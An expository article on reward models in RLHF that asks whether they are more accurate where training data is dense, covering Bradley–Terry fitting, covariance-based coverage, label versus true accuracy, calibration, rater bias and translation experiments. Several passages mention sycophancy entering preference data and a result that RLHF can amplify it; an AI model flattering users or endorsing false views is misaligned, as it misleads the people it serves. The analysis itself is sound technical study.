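# Are reward models more accurate where their training data is dense?

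## What is a reward model, and what do "dense" and "correct" mean for it?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single numerical score for the answer's quality. Developers train it on judgements of earlier answers, made by people or by another AI system, and then use its scores where asking those judges each time would be slow or expensive. It is best known for its use in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind the success of ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic method, in which developers train a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

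Developers often assume that a reward model can be trusted on the kinds of cases its training data covers well. This assumption is ambiguous because several different things can be plentiful in a dataset, and because a score can match the raters' judgment even when that judgment of the answer is wrong.

### From choices to scores

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two answers, and a label marking the preferred answer. In one of Anthropic's early interfaces, the rater held a conversation with the model and chose between two candidate replies. Some early projects used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie, but training kept only which side of the scale the rater had picked, so "slightly better" and "far better" became the same label. ChatGPT has shown its users two replies and asked which they like. UltraFeedback, a public dataset, was built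 by collecting ratings of single answers and pairing the top-rated one with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. In mathematics, software can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one without a rater. Lambert cautions that the chosen answer is often not a correct one. Both answers may be wrong, in which case the label records which was less bad.

Professional workforces produce the datasets for the most popular language models, but AI judges are now a cheaper alternative. Lambert estimates that a human preference costs about a dollar or more in 2026, and an AI judgement less than a cent. The judge is usually a language model with careful instructions. In constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, the judge is given a written principle and two answers, and picks the answer that fits the principle better. Other developers give the judge a rubric, which is a checklist for one prompt. Human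 labels are still used too. Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), for example, describes a reward model built on a 72-billion-parameter language model and trained on human preference pairs.

To build such a scorer, developers usually take an existing language model and add a small layer that turns its final internal state into one number. They then fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning comparisons into scores. If $r(x,A)$ is the score of answer A to prompt x, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A to B is

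$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose A scores 2.4 and B scores 1.4. The difference is 1, and σ(1) = 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 73%. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change these percentages, so a score of 2.4 means nothing on its own. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that it is not a probability that the answer is correct.

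Training minimises the average of a loss, $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, over all the pairs. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on score differences. If 73 of 100 raters choose A and 27 choose B, the loss on that comparison is lowest when the scores differ by almost exactly 1. The gap between two scores therefore estimates how the raters would split. A wide gap predicts that nearly all of them would choose the same answer, which can happen even when that answer is only slightly better.

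In reinforcement learning, developers use the scores to adjust the language model, aiming to raise the average score of its answers minus a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. In best-of-N sampling, they leave the language model unchanged, generate N answers and keep the one with the highest score. If four answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user sees the first. In rejection sampling, they select answers the same way, typically from 10 to 30 or more per prompt, and then train the language model on the selected answers. All three methods favor high scores, so they are more likely to favor an answer that the reward model overrates than one it underrates.

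### What can be dense

Data density means how many training comparisons lie close to a given case, under some stated measure of closeness. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the Bradley–Terry loss weights each error by how often the two answers are compared in the data. A mistake about a comparison that almost never occurs therefore adds almost nothing to the training loss, even if the data contains many nearby prompts.

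Training data can be dense in prompts, when thousands of users ask about the same topic. It can be dense in answers, when it holds many replies like the one being scored, which is less likely if the training answers came from a different language model than that reply did. It can be dense in labels per item, when many raters judged the same pair. It can also be dense in kinds of rater, when many people from each relevant group gave labels. A million labels from one professional workforce are weak evidence of how nurses or teenagers would have chosen.

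Combinations of features are the hardest to cover with training data. *DCRM* (2025) lists 11 features relevant to quality on which two answers can differ, including correctness, verbosity and truthfulness, and 21 more such as tone, humour and certainty. If each of the 11 can favour one answer, the other or neither, there are 3¹¹, or 177,147, possible contrasts for a single prompt. Whichever contrast the rater sees, the label is a single bit that records only which answer they preferred.

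Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 pairs of answers about safe doses of common painkillers, and raters label every pair correctly. In 9,900 pairs the correct answer is longer, because a weaker model wrote the short, wrong answers. In the other 100 the correct answer is shorter. The dataset covers its topic densely, but only 1% of its pairs separate correctness from length. A reward model that scored only length would match 99% of the labels. If half the comparisons in use paired a short correct answer with a long wrong one, and the rest resembled the 9,900, it would rank the better answer higher only half the time. The dataset also has no pairs in which both answers are correct and only the length differs, so nobody could learn from it whether raters value length for its own sake.

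Counts per category, the simplest measure of density, would miss this. They would report 10,000 pairs under "painkillers".

A finer measure uses a model's internal representation, which turns each text into a list of numbers, and takes the distance from a new case to its nearest neighbours in the training data. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used a similarity score of this kind to look for prompts that the same person had rated more than once in slightly different words. Seven pairs of prompts in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, passed the threshold, but only three pairs meant the same thing. In the other four, one prompt was plainly more harmful than the other and called for a different rating. Closeness also depends on the representation, so a claim that a case is "near the data" needs to specify which one was used. In *SparseRM* (2025), training answers and newly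 generated ones looked considerably further apart in a language model's ordinary internal state than in a reduced version built around features related to preference.

Data covariance measures the spread of the comparisons themselves. Each pair becomes a row of numbers, the features of one answer minus those of the other, and with n such rows in a matrix X the covariance is $\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}X^\top X$, in the notation of *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025). Its eigenvalues show how much the training pairs vary along each independent direction. For the painkiller data, code a difference in correctness or in length as +1 or −1:

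$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.98 \\ 0.98 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{eigenvalues } 1.98 \text{ and } 0.02.$$

The eigenvalue of 1.98 corresponds to the direction in which correctness and length rise together, and the eigenvalue of 0.02 to the direction in which one rises as the other falls. The small value means that the data varies little in that second direction, a gap that the count of 10,000 didn't show. Statistical theory relates the possible error in the fitted scores to this smallest eigenvalue, but the result covers only features included in the matrix.

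Pukdee and colleagues generalise the smallest eigenvalue into "connectivity", a measure of how well the training comparisons cover a particular test's cases. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback questions. Coverage only partly determined accuracy. SHP had the highest connectivity to the test, but the model trained on UltraFeedback's own training data was more accurate, at 82% against 78%. The researchers' explanation is that UltraFeedback also produced wider gaps between scores, which leave more room for error before a ranking flips.

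### What "correct" can mean

Accuracy in that experiment meant agreement with labels from another reward model. This is label accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the model scores the rater's chosen answer higher, whether the rater is a person or another model. True accuracy is the share in which it scores the better answer higher, as judged by a standard independent of the raters who made the training labels.

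Published work often treats agreement with human or AI rankings as correctness. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines accuracy against an unknown "ground truth reward" and notes that benchmarks estimate accuracy from such rankings, assuming that the ground truth underlies them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives reasons to doubt this assumption: raters work under time pressure and with ambiguous instructions, and may reward a confident answer that is wrong.

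A reward model can have lower label accuracy than another but higher true accuracy, so label accuracy alone cannot show which model is better. Suppose raters picked the better answer in 80 of 100 comparisons. A model that reproduces every label has a label accuracy of 100% and a true accuracy of 80%. A model that matches 90 of the labels could have a true accuracy anywhere from 70%, if the ten labels it departs from are all correct, to 90%, if they are all wrong.

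Measuring true accuracy requires tasks with checkable answers. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) drew 32 answers to each prompt from a single language model, checked them with methods such as running unit tests on code, and measured how well the reward models' scores tracked the results. Because all 32 answers came from one language model, a reward model could not succeed merely by recognising a stronger model's style. This approach does not work for every task. Lambert, for example, prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. There may be no standard for that beyond what readers prefer, in which case only label accuracy can be measured.

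Both kinds of accuracy also depend on the prompts and answers used to measure them. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores only the current language model's answers to the training prompts. Razin and colleagues warn that a benchmark built from other prompts and other models' answers can give a misleading accuracy figure.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the model is right. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. For a reward model the forecast is the Bradley–Terry probability. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts n predictions into bins $B_m$ by confidence and averages the mismatch:

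$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{freq}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|,$$

where conf is the average predicted probability in a bin and freq is how often the predicted outcome occurred. Say a model makes 600 predictions at 73% confidence and gets 70% of them right, and 400 at 95% confidence and gets 80% right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.03 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.078, or 7.8%. Real values vary a good deal: *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports 26.7% for a baseline model on RewardBench, a standard test set, and 5.2% for the best variant of its own method.

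Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, found that reward models that are well calibrated on the newer RewardBench 2 also tend to be accurate. The link was strong but imperfect, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions, where they suspect a small mistake turns a nearly perfect answer into a failure. In their example of how averages mislead, it rains on 20% of days in one season and 40% in another, so a constant forecast of 30% looks calibrated over both seasons together but is wrong in each. A reward model can likewise look calibrated over a whole test set while being overconfident on one part of it.

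Calibration has the same ambiguity as accuracy. If 73% of raters prefer a confident wrong answer, a reward model that predicts 73% is perfectly calibrated to the raters but still gives the wrong answer the higher score.

### Three sources of error, and the claim under test

A reward model can rank the worse answer higher because of random label noise, too little data, or systematic rater bias.

Random label noise isn't biased in any direction, so it averages out over many labels. One rater in Ghafouri and colleagues' data scored the same exchange, "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. These differences seem random rather than based on any opinion of the reply.

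When there is too little data, many different scoring rules fit the labels, as in the painkiller example. This creates epistemic uncertainty, uncertainty that more data or a better model could reduce. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares reward models that express this uncertainty by attaching an interval to each score.

Systematic rater bias pushes many labels in the same direction, so averaging them does not remove it. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) collects findings that raters favour agreement with the user and judge assertive answers to be more factual than they are, and that human and AI judges share several such biases. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is high in noise and low in bias, while AI-made data is the reverse. "Low" must be relative, since Lambert also lists wordiness and sycophancy (endorsing a user's view even when it is false) among the biases that get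 into preference data. Noise can also be hard to tell from bias. In PluriHarms, the less consistent raters, who might seem merely careless, gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, on a 100-point scale, than the more consistent ones. This difference does not establish which group was right about the harm.

The claim that reward models are more accurate where their data is dense can be read in two ways. The weak form is that the model predicts raters' choices better where comparisons are dense. The strong form is that it more often ranks the better answer higher there. Getting from the weak form to the strong one requires assuming that most raters in that region choose the better answer. If the painkiller dataset included every missing contrast, but people who trust a confident tone labelled all of it, the weak form could hold perfectly while the strong form failed.

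## What does statistical theory say more data will fix, and what will it leave?

The weak form of the claim, that a reward model predicts its raters better where comparisons are dense, is nearly a theorem. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved a version of it for a simplified reward model in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. A frozen language model turns each prompt and answer into a list of d numbers, its features φ. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, θ·φ, and training fits only the weights θ. They assumed that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with weights θ* that the learner must estimate from n comparisons.

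### How fast the fitted scores approach the raters'

With probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted weights satisfy

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^\star\|_{\Sigma} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad \|v\|_\Sigma=\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma v},$$

where C is a constant and Σ is the covariance of the comparisons, as in the painkiller example. The norm on the left has a plain meaning. Its square is the squared error in the predicted score gap, averaged over the training comparisons. So the typical error, on the kinds of comparison that fill the dataset, shrinks roughly as √(d/n). Four times as many labels halve it, and twice as many features raise it by about 40%.

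The constant C also grows with the widest score gap the theory allows, because near-unanimous comparisons carry little information about the size of a gap. To tell a gap of 3 from a gap of 4, the learner has to distinguish 95% agreement among raters from 98% agreement, which it can do only from the few votes that go against the majority.

To get from this average to a single comparison, let u be the features of one answer minus those of the other. The error in the predicted gap is then $u^\top(\hat\theta-\theta^\star)$, which equals the product of the vectors $\Sigma^{-1/2}u$ and $\Sigma^{1/2}(\hat\theta-\theta^\star)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that product is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths, so

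$$\big|u^\top(\hat\theta-\theta^\star)\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{u^\top\Sigma^{-1}u}\;\cdot\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Everything after the dot is the same for every comparison. The factor $\sqrt{u^\top\Sigma^{-1}u}$ is large when the training pairs seldom differed in the way these two answers do, and it is this theory's most exact definition of "sparse". If the whole right-hand side is smaller than the raters' true score gap, the model must rank the pair as the raters would.

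Suppose a dataset holds 10,000 pairs of short programs. In 9,900 of them the two programs differ only in readability, and in the other 100 they differ only in correctness. With each difference coded as 1,

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}0.99&0\\0&0.01\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \frac{1}{\sqrt{0.99}}\approx 1.005 \ \text{(readability)}, \qquad \frac{1}{\sqrt{0.01}}=10 \ \text{(correctness)}.$$

The bound is about ten times wider for a comparison that depends on correctness. If two programs differ in both respects, the factor is 10.05, so nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the direction with little data. The ratio is also about ten in the painkiller data, where the factor is 1.005 for pairs in which the correct answer is longer and 10 for pairs in which it is shorter.

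If raters split 55 to 45 on each feature, the true gap is 0.20 for both. The standard error of the fitted gap is about 0.02 for readability, which has 9,900 labels, and 0.20 for correctness, which has 100. The learner would practically always get the direction of the readability preference right, but would get the direction of the correctness preference wrong about one time in six.

Another 90,000 readability pairs would not tighten the bound for correctness, because they would cut the correctness entry of Σ to a tenth of its old value, which exactly cancels the gain from the larger n. Another 300 correctness pairs would halve the bound. If no pair differs in some feature, such as security, the bound for that feature stays about as wide as the largest weight the theory permits, however large n is. Zhu and colleagues point out that a learner able to choose its next comparison should look for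 the pair with the largest factor.

Changing the fitting method can't remove this dependence on coverage and dimension in general. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a worst-case lower bound on the error of any method that learns from a fixed set of comparisons, and the bound depends on both. When a different language model wrote the answers in the dataset, the bound depends on the coverage of that model's answers.

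The proof relies on frozen features, but developers usually train the features too. Zhu and colleagues extend the bound to curved reward functions, but the extended bound has a term that doesn't shrink as n grows, and they leave its removal as an open problem. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) warns that the bound does not automatically apply to neural reward models whose features and weights developers train together. If no setting of the model's parameters reproduces the raters' choices, some error can remain however much preference data there is. For example, a model that could score only length would still have some error on the painkiller questions.

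### Why a good average fit can still pick a bad answer

The covariance norm gives little weight to errors on rare comparisons, but a system that searches for the highest score can choose an answer because of one of those errors. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with one prompt and four answers.

| Answer | Features | True score | Comparisons in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | n − 1, all with B |
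| B | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | n − 1 with A, one with C |
| C | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | one, with B |
| D | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | none |

D is the best answer. The leading feature makes A and B bad, and only one comparison, between B and C, carries information about it. B wins that comparison about 27% of the time. When it does, the fitted weight on the leading feature is positive, and the learner is likely to choose A or B, which are at least one point worse than D. The expected loss stays above 0.1 at every n. In simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, repeated 100 times at each size, the error in the covariance norm fell as the lemma predicts, but the chosen answer stayed bad.

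Their remedy is pessimism. The learner subtracts from each answer's score a margin that grows with the sparsity factor, and picks the answer with the highest remainder:

$$\hat\theta^\top\phi(x,A) \;-\; \beta\,\sqrt{(\phi(x,A)-v)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\phi(x,A)-v)}.$$

Here β is the size of the error bound and v is a reference point, which is needed because only differences between scores are meaningful. With C as the reference, the error margins for A and B never shrink as n grows, because only one label links them to C. D's margin does shrink, although no rater ever saw D, because D differs from C exactly as A differs from B, and the data holds n − 1 comparisons of that kind. An answer can therefore be well covered without appearing in the dataset, provided the features are the right ones.

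*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) gives the general reasoning. An option with few samples can look best through luck alone, even when the data contains plenty of evidence for another good option. Choosing by the lower end of each confidence interval avoids this, and the guarantee then depends only on how far the learner underestimates the best option. In Zhu and colleagues' analysis, the shortfall therefore shrinks as 1/√n if the data covers the best answers well, even if it covers the bad ones poorly. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) proves the same rate for best-of-N sampling that selects answers by a similar lower bound.

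Developers can't compute the margin directly for a large neural network. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the usual penalty for drifting from the original language model has a similar effect, since it keeps answers within the region the data covers. Pessimism may be unnecessary when coverage is good enough. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) shows that, if the data meets a coverage condition, a learner can use its fitted preferences without adjustment and come within ε of the target, with a number of comparisons that grows only as 1/ε. The four-answer dataset, where one label decides everything, falls far short of good coverage.

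### What unlimited labels converge to

These guarantees all measure distance from θ*, which Zhu and colleagues define through the "ground-truth reward provided by a human". The proofs don't assume that the human is right. If raters consistently favour a confident tone, θ* has a positive weight on confidence, and the fitted weights approach θ* at the same √(d/n) rate. Pessimism doesn't protect against this, because its margin is smallest where the data is densest.

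With unlimited data, the training loss is the sum of two terms. The first is the entropy of the raters' choices, the unpredictability that no model can remove. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's predicted choice probabilities are from the raters' actual ones. It is zero only when the two match on every comparison in the data.

Now take a pair on which 55% of raters prefer the worse answer. The prediction matches the raters when σ(g) = 0.55, where g is the worse answer's score minus the better one's, so

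$$g = \ln\frac{0.55}{0.45} \approx 0.20.$$

The limiting model scores the worse answer higher, with an average loss of 0.688 on this pair. A model with an equal gap in the correct direction would have a loss of 0.708, so training moves the scores away from the correct ranking. The limiting model's label accuracy on this pair is 55%, the highest possible, but its true accuracy is zero.

Extra labels make the majority more likely to be wrong on this pair, because each label is wrong 55% of the time. A majority of 25 labels is wrong about 69% of the time, and a majority of 2,500 has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being right. If raters were right 70% of the time instead, a single label would be wrong 30% of the time and a majority of 25 only about 2% of the time. The fitted gap would approach ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, in the correct direction as labels accumulated. Random label noise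 of this kind shrinks the gap, which would be 2.94 if raters were right 95% of the time, but it doesn't change the ranking as long as raters are right more than half the time.

As labels accumulate, the uncertainty estimate becomes more misleading, as does the majority vote. If 25 labels split as expected, a 95% confidence interval for the gap in favour of the worse answer runs from about −0.6 to 1.0, which still allows the correct ranking. With 2,500 labels, it runs from 0.12 to 0.28. This narrower interval is a valid estimate of what raters prefer, but it excludes the correct ranking.

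These 2,500 labels need not all concern one pair. If the bias is tied to a feature, the model can learn the same weight from 2,500 different pairs with one label each. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) works through a smaller bias, caused by the state raters are in while they label. It moves a preference probability from 0.50 to 0.53, which adds only 0.12 to the score gap. Repeated across a class of prompts, though, it gives one style of answer a steady advantage, which later optimisation can make more visible. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves under idealised conditions that the sign of the raters' bias determines whether training makes the model more or less sycophantic.

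Comparisons remove systematic errors that affect both answers equally. A rater who is harsh on every answer about medicine, for example, lowers both scores in a pair by the same amount, so the difference is unaffected. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proves a result of this type for numerical ratings. Fitting the differences between answers to the same prompt eliminates the error from any distortion those answers share, although the estimate can be noisier, depending on how the answers' features differ. Comparisons don't remove the error from a rater's preference for a confident tone, because one answer usually sounds more confident than the other.

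### Raters who disagree with one another

A reward model also has to combine different people's preferences into a single score per answer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) shows that, with unlimited comparisons and no restriction on the score each answer can get, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their Borda score, the average chance of beating another answer drawn from the comparison set. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proves the same equivalence and credits it to Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024).

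This can rank a less popular answer first. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers P, Q, R in that order, 40% rank them Q, R, P, and each pair is compared equally often. P beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its Borda score is 0.6. Q beats P 40% of the time and always beats R, so its score is 0.7. The fitted model ranks Q above P and predicts that about 42% of raters would choose P over Q, when 60% would. Without R in the dataset, the model would rank P above Q.

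So even the weak form of the claim can fail with unlimited data. However many times raters compare P and Q, the model mispredicts which one the majority prefers, because the Bradley–Terry formula can't represent this mixture of raters. The model's ranking of P and Q depends on what else the dataset's builders put in the comparison set, not on the merits of either answer.

One response is to model the raters separately, but this requires more than pairwise labels. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a result by Qin and colleagues that identifying the hidden mix of preferences among raters requires rankings of three or more answers. In the example, a rater's full ranking would show which group that rater belonged to.

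Liu and colleagues use facts about each rater instead, such as age, education and familiarity with language models. Their model multiplies the score gap by a reliability term that depends on the rater's profile:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(s(\text{rater})\cdot[\,r(x,A)-r(x,B)\,]\big).$$

Raters with a positive s tend to choose the better answer, and raters with a negative s tend to choose the worse one. The researchers prove that, if the starting values are close enough to the true ones, the squared error in the jointly fitted parameters falls as 1/n, apart from an optimisation error that vanishes with further training steps. This improves on the pooled model because the learner can discount a group that tends to choose the worse answer, or even learn from that group's mistakes.

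However, it needs something from outside the labels, because reversing the sign of every s and every reward leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. For example, if half the raters pick the better answer 80% of the time and the other half pick it 20% of the time, the labels are equally consistent with the two groups having swapped roles and the worse answer being the better one. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026), which also learns rewards and worker competence together, describes an earlier model as in effect a mixture of this kind, where some choices follow a reward and others follow its negative. Liu and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by fixing part of the reliability function in advance. In their experiment, the fixed part was the first entry of the rater's profile, and the labels cannot confirm that choice.

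That experiment used 42,306 preference pairs that Liu and colleagues built from PRISM, a dataset of ratings by 1,500 people in 75 countries. Reliability, which they call rationality, was about 0.20 higher than the baseline group's for raters somewhat familiar with language models, and 0.08 lower for those unsure whether they had used one directly. Fluency in English added only 0.009. A high value means that a group's choices fit the shared score closely, which a group with a widespread bias could also achieve, and Liu and colleagues had no independent check on which answers were better. With 2,048 features and roughly 34,000 training pairs, √(d/n) is about 0.25 before the constant is included, so the covariance bound would still allow sizeable errors in the scores.

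### When the assumed model of the rater is slightly wrong

No formula for human choice is exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the formula produces only a small error in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies this for learning from demonstrations, where the learner watches a person act and infers their goal. It measures error in the human model by KL divergence and error in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters.

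Hong and colleagues prove a worst-case result for continuous actions. For any dataset, any assumed model of human behavior and any tolerance, there is a possible human who stays within that tolerance of the model in every state and whose most likely actions are the recorded ones, but for whom the reward error exceeds half the largest possible value. The proof makes this human deviate from the model only at the exact actions in the dataset, which Hong and colleagues regard as contrived. The construction needs continuous actions, so it does not transfer directly to a choice between two answers.

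Under a further condition, strong log-concavity, the picture is much better. Roughly, if raising a reward parameter has started to make an action less likely, raising it further must not make the action more likely again. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^\star\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\text{actual behaviour}\,\|\,\text{assumed behaviour})\big],$$

where c measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving the error in the human model halves the bound. The number of demonstrations does not appear on the right-hand side, so collecting more of them from the same misunderstood person leaves the bound where it was. The condition is not universal either: the paper includes a simple navigation problem that violates it.

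The experiments fit the optimistic result. In small grid worlds, simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping off course or cared too much about nearby rewards. In Lunar Lander, a game of steering a craft onto a pad, they misjudged the engine's power or were still learning to play. The reward error grew at most in proportion to the error in the human model. Hong and colleagues then recorded ten real players, who tended to crash because they misjudged gravity, and trained a policy to imitate their pooled play. The error in the inferred position of the landing pad fell as the assumed model moved from near-perfect play towards this imitation. The evidence is encouraging but narrow, because the reward was a single number and one pooled policy represented all ten people.

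A small error in the reward can still reverse a close ranking. If unbiased raters would pick the better of two answers 52% of the time, and a slight bias lowers this to 48%, the KL divergence between the actual and assumed choices is about 0.003 and the squared error in the fitted gap is about 0.026. Both are tiny, but the model now prefers the worse answer. This hardly matters to a user choosing between two nearly equal answers, but it matters more when an optimiser applies the same slight preference to millions of answers.

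Learning from human behaviour can be worse than ignoring it if the learner's model of the human is badly wrong. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) tested this, again using demonstrations, by simulating people with biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and the illusion of control. A learner that treated a systematically biased person as merely noisy could reach conclusions worse than its initial guess. But if it knew the bias, it often learned more than it could have from a perfectly rational person. In the paper's driving example, a rational driver behaves the same way whatever speed they prefer, while a short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake, which reveals the preference. Knowing the type of bias without its exact strength was enough to do better than assuming noise.

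## Are reward models more accurate and better calibrated close to their training data?

The error bounds above assume frozen features, so we need experiments to find out whether a fully trained reward model loses accuracy away from its training data, and how fast. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) reports the most direct experiment, a small one that moved one reward model's inputs away from its training data in controlled steps and measured the model's accuracy and calibration.

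### One small model, translated and scrambled

The model was OpenAssistant's reward model built on DeBERTa-v3-large, a text model with fewer than half a billion parameters. Its training data included Summarize From Feedback, a set of English posts with pairs of summaries, each pair labeled with the summary a rater preferred. LeVine and colleagues machine-translated the posts, the summaries or both into French, German and Spanish, one language at a time, and averaged the results.

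| Posts | Summaries | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% | 86.8% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% | 81.1% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% | 85.7% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% | 84.2% |

The model's average confidence is at most the sum in the last column, and equals that sum if the model was overconfident in every bin.

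Accuracy was highest on the English data, as the weak form of the claim predicts. Translating the posts lowered accuracy by 2 points, and translating the summaries lowered it by 6.6. Results were similar across the three languages, ranging from 65.2% for German summaries to 66.4% for Spanish ones. So this model's accuracy depended much more on whether the answers were familiar than on whether the prompts were.

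When the summaries changed language, accuracy dropped but confidence seems to have barely moved, from about 87% to 86%, so the model became more overconfident. When only the posts were in French, calibration improved even though accuracy fell, with the ECE dropping from 14.5% to 10.8%. Confidence fell by more, and since the model was too confident to begin with, this brought confidence and accuracy closer together.

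Translation tests only one distance from the training data, so LeVine and colleagues also corrupted the English text by varying amounts. They inserted, deleted or replaced each word with some probability, and ran ten random trials at each level. At 25%, a sentence about whether a relationship could be fixed came out as "whether this juryman vasty relationship can be trombidiid or not", and at 75% it was nonsense.

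As the summaries got more garbled, accuracy dropped before confidence did. With heavier corruption, confidence also dropped sharply and matched accuracy more closely. Calibration was therefore worst just outside the training data and best far from it, where it was better than on clean English text. The translated summaries behaved like summaries with about 15% of their words disturbed, a level at which calibration was poor.

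A reward model can be well calibrated far from its training data without being accurate there. Suppose a model is 85% confident and 60% accurate on slightly odd summaries, and 52% confident and 50% accurate on gibberish. Its calibration error is 25 points on the summaries and only 2 on the gibberish, even though its accuracy on the gibberish is no better than chance. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports ECE but never uses it to choose between methods, because even a predictor that always gives the base rate has an ECE of zero once calibrated.

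Dense training data and good calibration do not reliably go together. A low ECE may mean that the model is far from its training data and scores both responses about equally. Even on the kind of data it had trained on, this model was right 72% of the time with a stated confidence of about 87%. It was more overconfident still on data just outside that distribution.

The model's insensitivity to prompts is also a reason to be cautious about its accuracy. With completely random posts, the model had nothing to check a summary against, yet its accuracy and confidence fell less than the researchers expected. It was probably scoring the summaries largely on their own, by fluency, length or some other feature that raters tend to like. Like the length-scoring model in the painkiller example, it could match many labels without checking whether the summary is faithful to the post.

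This is early evidence from one small model on one task, and it is especially weak for heavily scrambled text. LeVine and colleagues say that scrambled words don't represent any real shift, and that it is unclear whether the original label still applies to a heavily scrambled pair. A clumsy translation can also ruin a good summary, so some of the 6.6 points may come from damage to the summaries.

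There seems to be no published repeat of the experiment on a larger reward model, but later work offers partial evidence. The models in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* all have 32 billion parameters, yet their calibration errors on RewardBench differed widely. The best-calibrated model was also the most accurate, at 91% against the baseline's 70%. Size alone evidently doesn't produce calibration, and training method matters a great deal, but the comparison doesn't separate cases near the training data from cases far from it.

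*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) comes closer to answering this question. It tests process reward models, which estimate the chance that a partial solution to a mathematics problem will end in a correct answer. These estimates can be checked without raters, against how often the partial solution actually leads to a correct answer. The models consistently overestimated success, especially on harder problems such as those from AIME, an American competition for school students. Standard recalibration methods also did badly on the AIME problems, which lay outside the data used for recalibration.

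That fits the pattern of overconfidence just outside the training data, but difficulty and distance from the training data are confounded here. The overestimates also grew when a weaker language model wrote the solutions. This could happen regardless of distance, because a weaker model is less likely to complete the same partial proof correctly, and the process reward model's score doesn't account for which model will complete it.

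### Twenty-three languages

Comparing languages gives a larger test of the same idea, because developers train most reward models mainly on English preferences. For *M-REWARDBENCH*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) translated the RewardBench test set into 23 languages and tested about two dozen models on it. Each language has about 2,870 comparisons, which keep the preferred answers from the English original.

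On average, every model did worse in other languages than in English. General language models prompted to act as judges lost about 3% on average and 6% at most. Trained scorers, the kind of reward model described at the start, lost more than 8% on average and over 13% at worst. So did "implicit" reward models, which are language models trained directly on preferences whose own probabilities serve as the score. One trained scorer, Tülu 2.5 13B, got 75.2% in Portuguese and 56.3% in Hindi. GPT-4 Turbo, acting as a judge, got between 81.9% and 85.2% in every language.

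The losses also varied by task. Among the ten best models, scores fell by an average of 6.2 points on ordinary chat but only 2.3 on reasoning, perhaps because code and equations look much the same in any language. A trained scorer built on Llama 3.1 8B lost 20.8 points on chat and 6.6 on reasoning.

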